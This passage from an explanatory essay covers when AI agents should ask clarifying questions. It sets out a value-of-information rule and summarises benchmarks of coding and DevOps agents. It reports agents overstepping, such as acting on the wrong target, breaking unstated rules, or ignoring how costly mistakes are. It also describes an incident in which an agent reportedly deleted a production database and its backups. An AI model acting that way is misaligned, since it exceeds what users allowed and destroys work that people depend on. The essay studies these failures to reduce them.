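These conditions favoured CLIPS, because it had a short list of possible goals (four gems, or between six and 12 household tasks) and its simulated partner planned in the way it assumed. CLIPS and its partner were a matched pair, the case that ranks highest in Milli and Dragan's theorem. The comparison with people is better evidence that the assumption is realistic, because CLIPS's choices of how to help had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average choices.

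CLIPS also avoids the inference that misled the pedagogic robot. It assumes that speakers mention a random selection of the important steps, so a missing step is at most weak evidence that the speaker doesn't want it. When a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, CLIPS brings both. A listener who assumed that the player chose their words carefully might have brought only one. CLIPS fills in what a speaker leaves out and seldom treats an omission as an exclusion. Filling in depends much less on the speaker having thought about the listener than treating omissions as exclusions does.

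### When to ask

CLIPS can't ask questions, so it has to act on its best guess. To see when a question would be better, let $p$ be the assistant's confidence in its best reading, $G$ the gain from doing the right thing, $L$ the loss from doing the wrong one, and $c$ the cost of a question to both sides. Acting at once is worth

$$pG - (1 - p)L$$

on average. If the answer tells the assistant exactly what to do, asking first is worth $G - c$. Asking is better when

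$$G - c > pG - (1 - p)L$$

which rearranges to

$$c < (1 - p)(G + L)$$

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the loss from a mistake, including the missed gain. In the Build What I Mean game, $G$ and $L$ were 10 and $c$ was 5, which gives the threshold of 0.75.

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to change a configuration file that is easy to restore. The right change saves 10 minutes, the wrong one takes 5 minutes to undo, and asking a question takes 3 minutes. The assistant should ask if it is less than 80 per cent sure what the developer means. If the developer instead asks it to delete "the test database" when there are two, and the wrong deletion would destroy two weeks of a colleague's work, or 4,800 minutes, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.94 per cent sure, with the other figures unchanged. At 95 per cent, it should change the file without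 asking, but deleting a database without asking would lose an average of about 240 minutes compared with knowing which one to delete.

No assistant's confidence is accurate to a hundredth of a per cent, so for irreversible actions the rule means asking whenever there is a second plausible candidate. The assistant can also reduce $L$, for example by backing up the database before deleting it.

This is a simple case of a calculation that *Value of Information* (2026) traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work on decision theory in 1961. In general, the assistant works out how much better it could act after each possible answer to each question it might ask, and picks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it. If no question is worth that burden, the assistant acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant called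 REVOIR that follows this rule, and compares it with a version that seeks as much information as possible. Under the rule, information has value only if it helps the assistant act better. If either of two red keys would open the door, the assistant doesn't need to know which one the player meant.

People may make a similar calculation. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when the best action they can choose now could turn out much worse than the one they would choose with full information. If so, uncertainty should affect their questions most when mistakes have serious consequences.

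How much a question disrupts someone depends on what else they are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that rely on the same person, so a question about one task takes attention that the others may need. The agent can search for the answer itself, though each failed search makes the next slightly less likely to succeed, or it can ask and do other work while it waits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that timing also matters. An agent that asks late may have to redo work based on a wrong guess, while one that asks immediately may interrupt someone about something the project files would have answered.

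The rule also assumes that the answer is correct. If the assistant would do the right thing after an answer only with probability $r$, it should ask when

$$c < (r - p)(G + L)$$

A user with a false belief about the problem may give an answer that is no more likely to be right than the assistant's own guess. In that case, a question isn't worth asking, no matter how high the stakes are.

### Do agents ask more when mistakes cost more?

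Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents stay within what a user intended. Their benchmark has 69 families of DevOps tasks (building, releasing and running software), such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings, for 2,208 prompts in total. The wordings differ in how clearly the user states the action and identifies the target, and in whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared or production system. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across the wordings, and the agents can act without anyone's approval.

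An agent overstepped if it acted on the wrong target or did more than it needed to. The table gives the share of all runs. In the rest, the agent refused, stopped, or only described what it might do. (A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.)

| Harness and model | Did only the right thing | Overstepped | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 38% |
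| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 45% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 32% |

In every configuration, the agent overstepped more often than it did the job safely. It overstepped in 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which it acted at all.

Unclear targets caused the most harm. Among runs in which agents acted, 68 per cent were safe when the target was described most clearly, but only 9 per cent were safe when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one" when several things fitted. Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but many still picked something plausible without asking.

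The size of the possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it could spread. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 42 per cent of the contained cases and 47 per cent of the others. Under the rule for asking, a large increase in $L$ should have changed far more decisions, so these agents seem to respond to $p$ and mostly ignore $L$.

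These findings call for caution because the prompts conveyed the danger only through their wording, and most of the models were small and cheap. Behavior also varied with the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex makes asking an explicit option. But the danger is real. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working on a staging task reportedly deleted the production database and its backups.

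### Gaps that an agent can't see

An agent can only ask about gaps it notices in its instructions. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, for 20,160 runs in all. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task and kept to the original rules.

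| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Constraint missing | 78% | 5% | 0% |

Most agents failed to finish when they had no clear goal. Without the constraints, they finished as often as ever but broke the rules almost every time. The zero in the last row is too harsh, because the agents had no way of knowing the rules. In one example, the prompt even told them to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", which included the material they weren't supposed to open. The pattern still makes sense, because an agent with no goal can tell that something is missing, as the manager's new assistant could from the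 word "usual", but has no sign that a prohibition has been left out.

Agents rarely asked questions. Across the six incomplete versions, they did so in 27 per cent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 9 to 11 per cent in the other three. Nobody answered, so runs in which an agent sensibly stopped to ask counted as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing those runs with the same system's results on the complete task. Success would have risen by 24 points for missing goals, but by only about 3 for missing or ambiguous constraints. Agents seldom ask about prohibitions, so users should state them at the start.

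### Asking well

Agents that ask for clarification can still do it badly. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) told eleven coding agents, mostly from 2025, to clarify 2,250 programming tasks with missing or vague details. A scripted user answered their questions. The agents didn't have to decide whether to ask, so the results measure only how well they asked.

GPT5-Coder recovered 95 per cent of the missing technical details, in an average of 1.5 turns. It tended to put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64 per cent in 2.4 turns, often asking about one detail and noticing only afterwards that it needed another. Each extra turn is another interruption, so combining questions lowers $c$. (The average counts only the details an agent recovered, which flatters agents that give up early. Aider with GPT-5 averaged 1.6 turns but recovered just 40 per cent of the details.)

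The agents had to get information that the user already had. In the RIFTS benchmark and in Build What I Mean, the user or speaker could also have supplied the missing information. In other cases nobody knows the answer yet, so the agent will have to look for it elsewhere.

### The instruction as evidence

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner tells an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The request makes sense given what the owner knows. But the logs show that most of the payments that timed out had gone through, and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent follows the instruction literally, it will charge those customers twice.

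In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of the outcome a user wants. They first studied 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52 per cent from what it had already seen.

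They then built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The opening instruction covered at most two of them. In the first condition, the agent treated the instruction as complete. In the second, it treated the instruction as evidence, inspected the project, and could run experiments or ask questions. In the third, it received the full list of requirements. The table shows the average share of requirements that four of the models met on the first attempt.

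| Model | Instruction as complete | Instruction as evidence | Full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32% | 49% | 89% |
| Kimi-K3 | 35% | 69% | 92% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 48% | 69% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50% | 66% | 94% |

Treating the instruction as evidence helped all eight of the stronger models, by 16 to 34 points. The share of tasks in which they met all five requirements was still 53 to 67 points lower than with the full list, and making a plan before starting didn't raise that share in any of the three models that tried it. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failures and found that 72 came from mishandling evidence. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it.

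This result is compatible with Milli and Dragan's, even though the literal approach lost badly here, because their literal robot was less literal. It used everything it saw to work out what the person wanted. The agents in the evidence condition also learned from the project, and didn't need to assume that the owner had left anything out on purpose. An assistant can therefore investigate thoroughly and still be cautious about reading hints into omissions.

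The agents in the DevOps tests also looked around the project and inferred what the user meant, but with much worse results. Each requirement in Liu and colleagues' tasks had evidence that settled it, but in the hardest DevOps prompts several targets fitted the description equally well. More looking wouldn't have shown which one the user meant, so the agent needed to ask.

Asking the shop's owner would have helped less, because the simulated users in these tasks answered from the same incomplete understanding that had produced the instruction. If the agent had asked "Should I retry every payment that times out?", the owner would probably have said yes. A better question would include what the agent had found: "Most of the payments that timed out went through. Should I check for a charge before trying again?"
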